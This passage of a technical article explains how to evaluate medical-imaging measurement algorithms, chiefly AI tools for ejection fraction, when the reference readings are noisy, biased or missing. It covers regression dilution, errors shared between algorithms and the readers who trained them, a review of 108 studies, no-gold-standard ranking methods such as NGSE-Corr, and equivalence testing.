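The other two values in the table come from real readers. Reyes-Toledo and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.3 points when two highly trained cardiologists measured the same scans, all chosen for adequate image quality. *Computer-assisted determination of left ventricular endocardial borders reduces variability* reports 6.0 points between experienced readers tracing by hand, and 12.4 between novices. If a novice's measurements were the reference standard, A and B would be almost impossible to tell apart.

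The assumed 3.6 points is close to what Baron, Berglund and colleagues (2018) found in *Test–retest reliability of new and conventional echocardiographic parameters*. Two examiners scanned each of 30 patients, and two readers measured both scans. The standard deviation of a patient's four measurements averaged 3.35 points. Baron and colleagues multiply this by 1.96 and conclude that a difference of 6.6 points between two measurements indicates a real change. But both measurements contain error, so the multiplier should be 2.77, which gives 9.3 points.

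A noisy reader who is right on average does not distort the estimated bias, which stays at +4 for A and zero for B. The reader's noise adds 13 to the mean squared difference for both algorithms, giving 33 for A and 29 for B, so the gap of 4 is the same as when the true values are known. But if the reader measures 4 points too high on average, A will look unbiased and B will look 4 points too low. The mean squared differences become 17 for A and 45 for B, so B looks much worse than A even though it is the better algorithm by this measure.

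*Designing image segmentation studies* similarly concludes that testing two programs on the same images reduces the effect of errors in the reference outlines, because an error where the programs agree counts equally against both. This does not work when the errors favour one program, for example when the reference outlines are too large and one program draws larger outlines than the other.

An investigator who knows the reader's variance can subtract it. For A, 17 − 13 gives the correct variance of 4. But both numbers have to be estimated. If the 17 comes from 100 patients and the 13 from 50 patients with two independent readings each, the 95% confidence interval for A's variance runs from about −3 to 11. The data would then be compatible with both a perfect algorithm and one whose standard deviation was 3.3 points.

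### Why the fitted slope is too flat

A noisy reference also distorts regression. The patients with the highest readings are partly those whose hearts the reader overestimated, so their true values tend to be closer to the average than their readings. The algorithm's measurements follow the true values, which makes the fitted line too flat:

fitted slope = true slope × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of the reader's error)

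When the patients' true values have a standard deviation of 10, the fitted slope for both A and B is 100 ÷ 113, or 0.88, although the correct slope is 1. If the patients average 50, B will seem to measure 2.3 points too high when the reader's value is 30 and 2.3 points too low when it is 70. Using the fitted line to correct B would make a sound algorithm worse. The error in the slope is larger when the patients' true values vary less. The slope is 0.66 when their standard deviation is 5 and 0.97 when it is 20.

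Averaging several readings reduces the error in the reference. With four independent readers, the reference variance falls from 13 to about 3, the fitted slope rises to 0.97, and the limits of agreement narrow to about 11 points for A and 17 for B. Having one person read each scan four times helps less, because a reader who tends to draw the outline too far out will do so every time. *Computer-assisted determination of left ventricular endocardial borders reduces variability* reports standard deviations of 3.5 points between repeated tracings by the same experienced reader and 6.0 points between different readers. Repeated tracings by one reader therefore show only about a third of the error variance, and averaging them would not reduce the rest.

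The choice between rereading and rescanning depends on the quantity being measured. Baron and colleagues found that ejection fraction measurements depended more on who read the scan than on who acquired it. For their other measurements, they found no significant difference between these two effects.

Errors-in-variables regression allows for error in the reference as well as in the algorithm. A common version, Deming regression, needs the ratio of the two error variances:

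r = variance of the algorithm's error ÷ variance of the reader's error

D = variance of the algorithm's measurements − r × variance of the reader's measurements

slope = (D + √(D² + 4 × r × covariance²)) ÷ (2 × covariance)

A's measurements have a variance of 104, the reader's have a variance of 113, and the covariance is 100. With the correct ratio, 4 ÷ 13, the slope is exactly 1. If the investigator assumes that A and the reader are equally noisy, the slope is 0.96. That is closer to 1 than 0.88 is, but the ratio should be estimated from repeat scans for the algorithm and readings by different people for the reference. The method assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, and it can't correct a constant bias in the reader.

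When the reference is noisy enough, it may be better to compare algorithms without one, as Liu and Jha found in a simulation of regression without truth.

### Algorithms trained on the readers who grade them

Reader error that is independent of the algorithm's makes every algorithm look worse than it is. Error that the two share has the opposite effect:

variance of the difference = algorithm's variance + reader's variance − 2 × correlation × algorithm's standard deviation × reader's standard deviation

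Suppose B's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the reader's, while A's are independent of the reader's. B's limits of agreement with this reader would shrink from 21 points to 15, compared with 16 for A. B would then look slightly more precise than A, although its random error is twice as large.

Such correlation is likely when the algorithm has learned from the reader. A network can learn a reader's consistent habits, such as cutting a corner near the heart valve or including the faint edge of a tumour, but not a momentary slip of the hand, which nothing in the image predicts. If the same reader's outlines serve as the reference, the learned habits do not count as errors. Algorithm and reader can also share errors without any training, for instance when part of the heart wall is missing from the image they both use.

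*Impact of individual rater style on deep learning uncertainty* (2021) gives a simple way to measure a reader's habits. For each image, the investigator counts the voxels in the reader's outline and subtracts the number in the consensus outline. The average of these differences is the reader's bias, and their standard deviation shows how consistent the reader is. The consensus may share the bias, particularly when all its members trained at the same hospital.

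Networks do learn such biases. *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* (2019) describes two identical networks, each trained on a different set of outlines of bleeding in the brain. The volumes the networks measured differed more, and more consistently, than the volumes in the two sets of outlines. This makes sense if training averages out each source's random errors but preserves its biases.

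The results of *That Label's Got Style* (2023) are less clear-cut. Its two datasets mixed careful outlines with rough ones that were generally too large, and networks trained on all the outlines drew areas that were too large. Training one type of network on only the careful outlines reduced the average excess from 6,019 to 4,879 pixels on images of skin lesions, but increased it from 370 to 584 pixels on microscope images of cells. The careful subset was also smaller, so a network trained on it may make more errors of other kinds.

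An independent reference can change what a study of AI concludes. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI program that had learned from a public collection's labels. When the students were scored against labels from the same collection, AI help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

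This suggests shared error, but the evidence is not strong. The odds ratios were similar (1.23 and 1.16), and leaving out nearly half of the images makes any real benefit harder to detect. The panel members also agreed poorly on the exact grade before discussing the cases, and Baltay and colleagues present their labels as a competing reference, without claiming that they are better. Because the task was classification, the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen with measurements such as ejection fraction.

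The reference can also come from software. *Recommendations to Optimize the Use of Volumetric MRI in Huntington's Disease* accepts manual tracing for comparing brain volumes at one time, but considers it too variable for measuring change and proposes a carefully tested program as the benchmark instead. The program would be more consistent than a person, but a new program built on similar methods might share its errors and score well for that reason. The same risk arises when a reader edits a program's outline, which is why *RIDGE* asks investigators to report doing so. It also arose in the lung nodule study in which a radiologist read the scans with the help of one of the two competing programs.

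### Can an algorithm be better than its reference?

An algorithm can be more accurate than the person who labeled its training images. That person's random errors partly cancel over hundreds of images, so the algorithm may learn their systematic errors but have less random error. Measuring agreement with the same person can't prove this, because every disagreement counts against the algorithm even when the algorithm is right.

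Algorithms are often judged to be as good as an expert if they differ from one expert no more than a second expert does. This argument assumes that the errors are independent. In the example, the two readers have limits of agreement 20 points wide. A's limits against either reader are 16 points wide and B's are 21, which correctly suggests that A is more precise than a reader and B slightly less. In Leclerc and colleagues' study, the ejection fractions from the best networks differed from the first cardiologist's by 5.6 points on average, which was less than the difference between cardiologists and slightly more than the difference between the first cardiologist's own two readings. But the networks had trained on that cardiologist's outlines, so one would expect this result even if they had merely learned the cardiologist's habits.

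A better test would have the network, the original cardiologist and a reader who had no part in the training all measure the same patients. If the network agrees with the new reader more closely than the cardiologist does, it has probably improved on the cardiologist.

Comparing an algorithm's error with published figures for other patients gives weaker evidence. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) reports that the SonoBase model had an average error in ejection fraction of 6.6 percentage points on 100 CAMUS patients when someone supplied a box around the ventricle. This is within a published range of 5.9 to 6.9 percentage points for the difference between readers. When the person marked a single point instead of a box, the error was 8.9 percentage points, which is above that range. The reference also limits the score, because ejection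 fractions calculated from the dataset's own outlines had a correlation of only 0.94 with its reference values.

Pooled results don't settle the question either. *Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function* (Roberts, Sanyaolu and colleagues, 2025) found an average ICC of 0.85 between AI and clinicians and 0.83 between clinicians. Each average comes from three studies, the confidence intervals overlap, and an ICC depends on how much the patients differ. Roberts and colleagues suggest that AI may be more reliable than manual measurement because its own ICC was 0.92, but that figure comes from a single study.

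Comparing measurements from repeat scans requires no reference. *AI in Echocardiography* cites a study by Olaisen and colleagues in which AI measurements varied less between repeat scans than measurements by different readers did, and no more than those of a single reader. This is good evidence of precision, but it can't reveal a bias. To claim that an algorithm is closer to the truth than an ordinary reader, an investigator must also compare both with a better reference, such as the average of several independent readers or a careful MRI measurement.

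Investigators can also compare measurements by how well they predict later events. Pellikka and colleagues related ejection fractions from each imaging method to deaths during follow-up, and an investigator could do the same with an algorithm's measurements and a cardiologist's. Better prediction by the algorithm would not prove that it measures ejection fraction more accurately, because an algorithm that works directly from video might respond to signs of age or illness unrelated to ejection fraction.

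### The evidence from 108 studies of AI ejection fraction

The largest body of evidence on AI measurement against imperfect references concerns ejection fraction. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Continuous Quantification of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* (October 2026), Dembi, Patankar and colleagues reviewed 108 journal articles on AI that measures ejection fraction from standard ultrasound scans of adults. They searched four databases for articles published since 2015 and checked those articles' references and the later papers that cited them. They excluded preprints, conference papers and studies of handheld devices.

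The studies used different patients, references and units of analysis, so Dembi and colleagues did not pool them. They took one main result from each study and reported the median, giving small and large studies equal weight.

| | Median | Middle half of studies | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, ignoring direction | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 3.4 | 68 |
| Mean absolute error | 4.9 points | 4.0 to 5.7 | 62 |
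| Width of the limits of agreement | 26 points | 22 to 30 | 66 |

Average bias was thus small in most studies, but errors in individual patients were often large. Of the 66 studies that gave limits of agreement, only 10 met a standard of ±10 points. Dembi and colleagues chose this standard because treatment thresholds lie about 10 points apart and repeat readings by experts usually agree to within 10 points. A study met the standard if its limits were no more than 20 points apart, even if they were not centred on zero. Algorithm A, whose limits against the example reader run from −4 to +12, would therefore pass even though its upper limit exceeds 10.

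This standard is stricter than it looks because it requires the algorithm to be at least as precise as the expert, if their errors are independent. When the expert's standard deviation is 3.6 points, the limits of agreement can be as narrow as 20 points only if the algorithm's standard deviation is no more than 3.6.

The reference was almost always another ultrasound measurement:

| Reference for the main result | Studies | Median width of limits (studies reporting it) |
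|---|---|---|
| Expert ultrasound measurement | 44 | 24.6 (34) |
| Labels from a public dataset | 42 | 25.8 (18) |
| Routine clinical report | 16 | 29.2 (9) |
| MRI | 4 | 30.2 (4) |
| Three-dimensional ultrasound | 2 | 11.9 (1) |

Noisier readings could explain the wider limits against routine reports, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure. Dembi and colleagues attribute the wider limits against MRI to known differences between the two imaging methods. They could not judge the quality of the reference in 50 of the 108 studies, mostly because the article did not say who had made the measurements or how.

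Half of the studies used one of two public datasets, EchoNet-Dynamic or CAMUS, and 37 used only public data. The 108 results are therefore far from independent. If the readers who annotated a popular dataset measured in an unusual way, dozens of algorithms would learn to do the same and score well when tested against those readers' measurements.

In 34 studies, the main result came from external testing, on data from a hospital or dataset not used in training. Of these, 29 tested commercial products. Another 24 studies reported some external result. The median width of the limits was 29 points in external tests and 25 in tests on held-back data from the original source. Different products may explain part of that gap, so comparisons within a study are more informative. Eighteen studies gave the mean absolute error for both kinds of test. It was higher in the external test in 14 of them, with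 a median difference of 0.6 points. This is a modest loss, although a new hospital's readers may also differ from those who supplied the training data.

Only 27 studies reported how often the software produced a measurement. The median rate was 96% (range 51% to 100%), and nine studies were below 90%. Also, 28 studies removed examinations with poor images or missing views before the analysis. Agreement in everyday use is therefore probably worse than the published figures.

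The study designs have other weaknesses. Eighty-six studies used only existing scans. Dembi and colleagues rated only 17 studies at low risk of bias in every respect. These had somewhat narrower limits (24 points) but a larger median bias (3.0 points), and only one of the 13 that gave limits met the ±10 standard. Dembi and colleagues conclude that AI measurements are better suited to assisting an expert than to replacing one, but note that some individual tools met the standard.

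Some of the 26 points must come from the readers. Dembi and colleagues say their data cannot show how much, but it can be estimated roughly if the readers' errors are independent of the algorithm's. Limits 26 points wide correspond to a standard deviation of 6.6 and a variance of 44.

| Reader's standard deviation | Reader's share of the variance | Width of limits without reader error |
|---|---|---|
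| 2.3 | 12% | 24 |
| 3.6 | 30% | 22 |
| 6.0 | 82% | 11 |

Removing the error of the reader in the earlier example would narrow the limits only from 26 to 22 points, so most of the disagreement would remain. If the reader were as variable as the experienced ones in *Computer-assisted determination of left ventricular endocardial borders reduces variability*, the same subtraction would make the algorithm look quite precise. The calculation describes a hypothetical study at the median, and is not a pooled estimate or a result for any particular product. The algorithm also doesn't account for all of the remaining disagreement, since some studies compared measurements from different scans.

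Shared error would have the opposite effect. If the algorithms have learned their readers' habits, the limits of 26 points are narrower than they would be against independent readers, and the algorithms' own errors are larger than they appear in the table. Dembi and colleagues recommend that future studies compare AI with readers, and readers with one another, in the same patients.

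## Comparing algorithms with no reference standard

When a hospital runs algorithms A and B on the same patients without a reference standard, it can see how much they disagree but not which one is more precise. If A's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and B's have one of 4, the standard deviation of their differences is √(4 + 16), or about 4.5 points, and it would be the same if the two values were swapped. Adding a third algorithm lets the hospital work out which is more precise, provided that the three make their errors independently.

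### How three algorithms reveal each other's precision

Patients differ in their true ejection fractions, so the three algorithms' measurements tend to rise and fall together from patient to patient. Independent errors do not. The covariance between two algorithms therefore reflects only the true differences between patients:

covariance of 1 and 2 = slope 1 × slope 2 × variance of true values

An algorithm's own variance also includes its error:

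variance of 1 = slope 1² × variance of true values + error variance of 1

Now multiply algorithm 1's covariance with 2 by its covariance with 3, and divide by the covariance of 2 and 3. The slopes of 2 and 3 cancel, which leaves the part of algorithm 1's variance that comes from true differences. Comparing this with its whole variance gives

variance of 1 × covariance of 2 and 3 ÷ (covariance of 1 and 2 × covariance of 1 and 3) − 1 = error variance of 1 ÷ (slope 1² × variance of true values)

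Suppose algorithm C has a slope of 1 and a random error of 3 points. The true values have a variance of 100, so each pair of algorithms has a covariance of 100.

| | Variance of measurements | Result of the formula | Square root | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 116 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 4 |
| C | 109 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 3 |

The square root is the error as a fraction of the standard deviation of the true values. Multiplying by that standard deviation, 10, gives the errors in points. An investigator who doesn't know the standard deviation can still conclude that B's error is twice A's.

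Two algorithms are not enough because they provide only three numbers (two variances and a covariance) for four unknowns: the true part and the error part of each algorithm's variance. Three algorithms provide six numbers for six unknowns. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* derives a similar rule for diagnostic tests, the "Rule of Three", which requires at least three observations per person.

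In a real study, the variances and covariances are only estimates. If all the errors are normally distributed, a study with 100 patients would rank A, C and B correctly about 92% of the time, and one with 50 patients about 80% of the time. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for A's error runs from about 0.9 to 2.7 points.

The third method can be a cardiologist's readings instead of software, even if the readings have a random error of 3.6 points, because the formula doesn't treat any of the three methods as correct. A study with a noisy reference standard can therefore treat that standard as one of the methods instead of as the truth.

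### When algorithms share errors

Products trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Suppose A and C learned from the same readers, and their errors have a covariance of 3 (a correlation of 0.5). The covariance of their measurements rises from 100 to 103, and the formula attributes the extra 3 to true differences between patients. A and C then look more precise than they are, and B looks less precise.

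The harm can be greater when B and C share errors instead. With the same correlation of 0.5, their errors have a covariance of 6.

| | Actual error | Estimate if A and C share errors | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| B | 4 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| C | 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

In the last column, the most precise algorithm ranks last. Adding patients wouldn't correct the ranking, because the estimates would converge on the wrong values.

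This method can't detect an error that all three algorithms share equally. If noise in the image adds the same random error of 3 points to every algorithm's measurement, A's total error rises to 3.6 points, but the formula still gives about 2. Repeat scans would reveal this error. If A instead overestimates one patient's ejection fraction on every scan, a comparison with B and C will reveal the error, but repeat scans won't. The error that this method estimates is therefore not quite the same as the within-subject standard deviation from a test-retest study.

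Measuring each patient with different types of scanner would make the errors more independent, but the true value might then change between scans. Kupinski, Hoppin and colleagues (2002), in *Estimation in Medical Imaging without a Gold Standard*, point out that a patient's heart rate, and so the ejection fraction, may change inside an enclosed MRI scanner.

### Regression without truth

A more general technique, which Kupinski and colleagues named "regression without the truth", fits a line relating each method's measurements to the true values without knowing those values. Hoppin, Kupinski and colleagues (2002) set out the mathematics in *Objective Comparison of Quantitative Imaging Modalities*, using ejection fraction as their example. They wanted to know which method was better, which can't be determined from the limits of agreement between two methods.

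The technique assumes the usual linear model, in which each method has its own slope, intercept and normally distributed random error. It also assumes a form for the distribution of the patients' true values. Hoppin and colleagues tried the beta distribution, which lies between two fixed limits and can be symmetric or skewed, and a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1.

For any proposed slopes, intercepts and errors, the model gives the probability of a patient's measurements if the true value were 40%, or 50%, or any other number. The technique weights each probability by how common that true value is under the assumed distribution, and adds them up:

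likelihood for one patient = ∫ probability of the measurements given the true value × probability of the true value d(true value)

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of the patients' likelihoods. A computer searches for the slopes, intercepts, errors and distribution shape that maximize it. The calculation doesn't need any patient's true value, because the integral averages over the possible values.

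The usual figure for ranking the methods is

noise-to-slope ratio = standard deviation of the random error ÷ slope

The ratio of random error to slope is the random error that remains after recalibration, in the units of the true value. A method with a slope of 0.5 and a random error of 1.5 points has a ratio of 3, so it is less precise than method A, whose ratio is 2, even though its raw measurements scatter less.

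Ranking by this ratio also gives the same order if the investigator misjudges the width or location of the distribution of true values. If the assumed distribution is half as wide as the real one, every slope must double to fit the same measurements, so every noise-to-slope ratio halves. A, B and C would then have ratios of 1, 2 and 1.5 instead of 2, 4 and 3, and their order would stay the same. Shifting the assumed true values up or down changes the intercepts but not the ratios.

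Hoppin and colleagues saw this effect in simulations of 100 patients and three methods. When they assumed that all ejection fractions were equally common, the distribution was too wide and the three slopes came out too low by roughly the same amount. The slopes kept their order, and the estimates of random error stayed accurate. Fitting the shape of the distribution instead made the slopes more accurate.

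Kupinski and colleagues compared the technique with ordinary regression on the true values. Ordinary regression did better, as expected, but its advantage shrank as the number of patients grew. The technique also worked with only two methods, because the assumed distribution provides information that the variances and covariances lack. However, relying on that information makes the result more dependent on the assumed distribution.

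### Allowing for correlated errors

The 2002 technique assumed independent errors, and Hoppin and colleagues named correlated errors as a subject for future work. *A no-gold-standard technique for objective assessment of quantitative nuclear-medicine imaging methods* (Jha, Caffo and Frey, 2016) removed the need to know the lowest and highest possible true values. *A no-gold-standard technique to objectively evaluate quantitative imaging methods using patient data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) developed the theory for correlated errors and for curved relationships between measured and true values.

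*No-gold-standard evaluation of quantitative imaging methods in the presence of correlated noise* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) first tested the version that allows for correlated errors. This version ranked three invented methods correctly in 83% of 160 simulated datasets and found the most precise one in about 97%. *NGSE-Corr* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) developed and tested it more fully. For three methods, NGSE-Corr estimates 16 quantities: three slopes, three intercepts, three error variances, three error covariances, and four numbers that describe the distribution of true values.

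If the true values follow a normal distribution, no technique can estimate unrestricted error covariances from such data. The measurements are then normally distributed too, and their means, variances and covariances describe them completely. Very different explanations can fit those numbers equally well. For example, the measurements of A, B and C could have arisen in either of these ways:

| | Slope | Random error | Noise-to-slope ratio |
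|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent errors | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A, errors shared with B and C | 0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| B, either explanation | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C, either explanation | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the second explanation, A's errors have a covariance of 10 with B's and with C's. A's measurements then have a variance of 81 + 23, or 104, and a covariance of 90 + 10, or 100, with each of the others. These values are the same as under the first explanation, and a different intercept keeps the mean the same. A is the most precise algorithm under the first explanation and the least precise under the second, and we couldn't tell which is right by measuring more patients.

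NGSE-Corr avoids this by assuming a beta distribution. If the true values are skewed, the measurements will be too, and the skew can't come from normally distributed errors, which are symmetric. Comparing the skew across the methods' measurements therefore helps separate their slopes from their errors. This helps less as the distribution of true values gets closer to normal.

The simulations by Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. With 200 true values per dataset, NGSE-Corr ranked three methods correctly in 77% and 81% of datasets when the true values were skewed, but in only 53% when they followed a symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distribution. It identified the most precise method in 96% and 94% of the skewed datasets and 75% of the symmetric ones. Guessing would give the right ranking 17% of the time and the most precise method 33% of the time, so the technique is still useful for symmetric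 data, although its rankings are much less reliable.

In another set of 1,800 datasets, all with skewed true values, Liu and colleagues varied the correlation between the methods' errors from about 0.1 to as much as 0.75 for one pair. NGSE-Corr ranked the methods correctly in 85% of these datasets. Liu and colleagues don't report running the older technique on the same data, so these results don't show how much the correlated-error model improved the ranking.

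### The trial in virtual patients

Liu and colleagues also tested NGSE-Corr in a virtual imaging trial. They simulated 1,054 men with prostate cancer that had spread to the bones, each treated with the radioactive drug radium-223. The aim was to measure how much of the drug had collected in different parts of the body, which is hard because SPECT scans of these patients detect only about 5,000 photons per slice.

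Three methods measured the uptake. The simplest reconstructed an image and corrected only for radiation absorbed in the body. The second also corrected for scatter and detector blur. The third, LC-QSPECT, estimated uptake directly from the scanner's raw data, without reconstructing an image.

Each trial used 50 patients and four regions per patient, giving 200 measurements per method. Across 100 trials, NGSE-Corr produced the same ranking as the true values in 91% (95% confidence interval 84% to 95%) and identified the most precise method in 95% (89% to 98%). With 200 patients per trial, it was right every time. The confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow at that size, because the trials drew overlapping samples from the same 1,054 patients.

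These results are more impressive the less the methods differed. Liu and colleagues used slopes and errors from this trial in their later simulations, and those figures imply noise-to-slope ratios of about 0.11, 0.09 and 0.009 kBq/ml. The best method was therefore about ten times as precise as the next, yet NGSE-Corr failed to identify it as the best in five of the 100 smaller trials. The other two methods were harder to separate because their ratios were only about 18% apart, but the technique did this well.

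The same figures imply error correlations of only about 0.03 to 0.13, so the trial, though realistic in many respects, hardly tested the main feature of NGSE-Corr, its allowance for correlated errors. All three methods also used the true boundaries of each region, so the trial left out segmentation error.

The investigators also used some knowledge of the answer to limit the technique's search to slopes between 0.75 and 1.25 and a highest true uptake between 2.30 and 2.50 kBq/ml. In real patients, nobody may know the highest true uptake that precisely. A wrong range might have little effect on the ranking, since rescaling the true values doesn't change it, but this is worth testing with wider limits.

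### Noisy references, phantoms and more patients

An investigator with an imperfect reference standard can either treat it as the truth or do without it. In a March 2026 simulation of three invented SPECT methods, Liu and Jha compared using the reference with NGSE-Corr, which doesn't need one. Using the reference ranked the methods more accurately when its random error was small, but NGSE-Corr was more accurate once that error passed a certain level.

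The example of A and B shows why a noisy reference does worse. If a reader with a random error of 3.6 points is treated as the truth, ordinary regression gives noise-to-slope ratios of 4.4 for A and 5.9 for B, instead of 2 and 4. A still ranks first on average, but the relative gap is much smaller, so chance reverses the order more often in small studies.

Liu and Jha's reference had no bias, and its errors were independent of the methods being tested. A real reader whose outlines trained one of the algorithms would be a worse reference, because shared errors can reverse the ranking of the methods even in a large study. But the simulation also favoured NGSE-Corr, because the data met all its assumptions. The level of reference error at which NGSE-Corr outperforms a reference also depends on the number of patients and on how much the methods differ, so a single threshold won't apply to every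 study.

Another option is to add measurements of phantoms, which are objects whose true values are known. Liu and Jha (2026) combined the likelihoods for patients and phantoms in *Extending Regression Without Truth to Integrate Ground-Truth Measurements*. In their simulation, ten phantom measurements and ten patients were enough to identify the most precise of three methods nearly 100% of the time. This could be valuable for rare diseases and early drug trials, which have few patients.

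However, the phantom data were probably the main reason the approach identified the best method in this simulation. That method had a noise-to-slope ratio of 0.09, against 0.17 and 0.22 for the others. With gaps that large, ordinary regression on the ten phantom measurements alone would pick the right method more than nine times in ten. The approach also assumes that each method has the same slope, intercept and random error in phantoms as in patients. If one method benefits more than another from the phantoms' simplicity, the phantom data could favour the wrong one.

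Before collecting data, an investigator can calculate the best ranking accuracy to expect. Liu and Jha (2024), in *How accurately can quantitative imaging methods be ranked without ground truth*, used the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have. The calculation has three steps:

- From the likelihood, find the smallest possible variances and covariances of the estimated slopes, errors and other quantities.
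- Convert these into the variances and covariances of the noise-to-slope ratios.
- Assuming that the estimated ratios are normally distributed around the true ones, calculate the probability that they fall in the right order.

In their example, three methods had independent errors and ratios of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10. With 100 patients, the technique could rank all three correctly at most 90% of the time, but it could pick out the best method practically every time. With 300 patients, it could rank them all correctly. The older technique came close to these limits in simulations.

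To use the bound, the investigator must guess the slopes and errors, perhaps from a pilot study. The bound also assumes the model is correct. A low value is therefore a good reason to recruit more patients, but a high one doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

### Checking the assumptions

With real patients, nobody can check the ranking against the truth, so investigators check whether the assumptions are plausible. To check linearity, they can plot the methods' measurements against one another. If the points for two methods follow a curve, at least one is not linear in the true value. Liu and colleagues found that NGSE-Corr tolerated slight curvature but became less accurate as the curvature increased.

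A straight-line relationship between two methods is weaker evidence of linearity than one between a method and the true values. If every program draws tumour boundaries 0.2 mm too far out, the volumes they measure will agree perfectly, even though none is linear in the true volume. Realistic simulations or phantoms can reveal this shared nonlinearity.

Consistency checks test whether the fitted model could have produced the data. *Evaluation of Estimation Accuracy without a Gold Standard* (2016) describes three such checks. University of Arizona researchers developed them when they first applied the technique to real patients' ejection fractions, measured with three segmentation algorithms. In one check, they recalibrated the raw measurements with the estimated slopes and intercepts and compared the result with the estimated distribution of true values. A failed check means the model or its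 estimates are unusable, but passing all three doesn't prove the method worked.

A model can pass the checks and still be wrong if the algorithms share errors. When A and C share errors, the wrong estimates of 1.0, 4.4 and 2.4 points reproduce the measured variances and covariances exactly. If the true values are also normally distributed, the wrong model fits the data as well as the right one, so no check based on those measurements could tell them apart.

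Investigators can use a bootstrap to measure how much chance affects the ranking. They randomly draw a new sample of the same size from the original patients, allowing repeats, and rank the methods again. After many repetitions, they count how often each method comes first. If a patient has several tumours, it is safer to draw whole patients than individual tumours, because tumours in one person may be similar.

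*Practical no-gold-standard evaluation framework for quantitative imaging methods* (2017) used a bootstrap to compare four ways of outlining head-and-neck tumours on PET scans of real patients. The same method consistently ranked as the most precise when the analysis included more than 80 tumours. This shows the ranking was stable, but a bootstrap can't detect a wrong assumption. If B and C share errors, as in the earlier example, C will rank ahead of A in nearly every resample of a large study.

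### Precision without bias

All these techniques rank algorithms by precision. They would rank A ahead of B because A's noise-to-slope ratio is half of B's, but they would not reliably detect that A reads 4 points too high. If all the true values were 4 points higher and all the intercepts 4 points lower, the measurements would be the same. The estimated intercepts therefore depend on what the investigator assumes about the range of true values.

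This matters little for following one patient over time, but a great deal for a decision based on a single measurement. A hospital could use NGSE-Corr to choose the more precise algorithm and a phantom study to estimate its bias.

A single noise-to-slope ratio also requires the random error to be the same at every true value. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in medical images the error may depend on signal strength, in which case a single ratio may be the wrong measure. An algorithm could be the most precise for large tumours and the least precise for small ones. Taking logarithms may make the errors more even, but the relationship between measured and true values must then be linear on the logarithmic scale.

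Getting enough patients is a practical obstacle. Taking several measurements from each patient helps, and Liu and colleagues found that similarity between the true values within a patient did little harm. However, they tested this with the slopes and errors from their virtual trial, where the best method was ten times as precise as the others, so the result may not hold for closely matched products.

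Abhinav Jha, who led the NGSE-Corr project, suggests that developers of AI methods, physicians and regulators could use the technique (Ogliore, *Technique evaluates reliability of imaging measurements used in medical decision-making*, an announcement from Washington University in St. Louis). AI products would be a demanding application because several may have learned from the same public dataset, which would make their errors more strongly correlated than those in the virtual trial. None of the three methods in that trial was a trained neural network, and Liu and colleagues have not yet validated NGSE-Corr in real patients. A useful next test would be to run several AI products on patients for whom a good reference exists, apply NGSE-Corr without the reference, and check whether its ranking of the products matches the ranking based on the reference.

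## Showing that an algorithm is better, equivalent or interchangeable

A ranking shows which algorithm came first, but not whether its lead could be due to chance or is large enough to matter to patients. Developers also often want to claim that a new, faster algorithm is as good as the old one. A common mistake is to base this claim on a test that found no significant difference.

Suppose a hospital runs algorithms A and B on six patients. A reads 4 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.7 to 8.7 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes 8 points, so six patients are too few to show either that the algorithms differ or that they agree. With 10,000 patients, even a difference of 0.1 points would be significant, although it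 would hardly ever affect treatment.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

To support a claim, researchers must reject the null hypothesis that contradicts it. In the table, "extra error" is the average size of the new algorithm's errors minus the average size of the old one's. "Difference" is the average difference between the two algorithms' measurements. The margin is the largest extra error or difference that users would accept.

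| Claim | Null hypothesis to reject |
|---|---|
| Superiority: the new algorithm has less error | Extra error is zero or more |
| Non-inferiority: the new algorithm is not worse by as much as the margin | Extra error is at least the margin |
| Equivalence: the measurements agree on average to within the margin | Difference is at least the margin in either direction |

Two algorithms can have the same amount of error and still give different measurements. If one always reads ejection fraction 4 points too high and the other 4 points too low, a patient's ejection fraction will appear to change by 8 points when the hospital switches from one to the other.

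The usual method for showing equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure. One test asks whether the difference is above the lower limit, and the other asks whether it is below the upper limit:

(average difference + margin) ÷ standard error

(margin − average difference) ÷ standard error

Both results must exceed a critical value, which is about 1.66 for 100 patients if each test has a 5% error rate. The same procedure can test whether an algorithm's average error is close to zero. Suppose B's average error in 100 patients is zero, with a standard error of 4 ÷ √100, or 0.4 points. With a margin of 2 points, both results are 5, so B passes easily.

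Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin is simpler and gives the same answer. B's interval is about ±0.7 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. The two tests don't need a stricter error rate, because B must pass both and its true average error can't be beyond both limits at once.

An algorithm can be equivalent even if its average error is significantly different from zero. If B's average error had been 1 point, the interval would run from 0.3 to 1.7, which excludes zero but stays within the margin. With an average error of 1.5 points, the interval would run from 0.8 to 2.2. B would then fail to show equivalence because the interval extends beyond the margin, even though the average error itself is within it.

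The margin largely determines how many patients a study needs. When the true difference is zero, the number that gives a 90% chance of showing equivalence is approximately

number of patients = (3.29 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ margin)²

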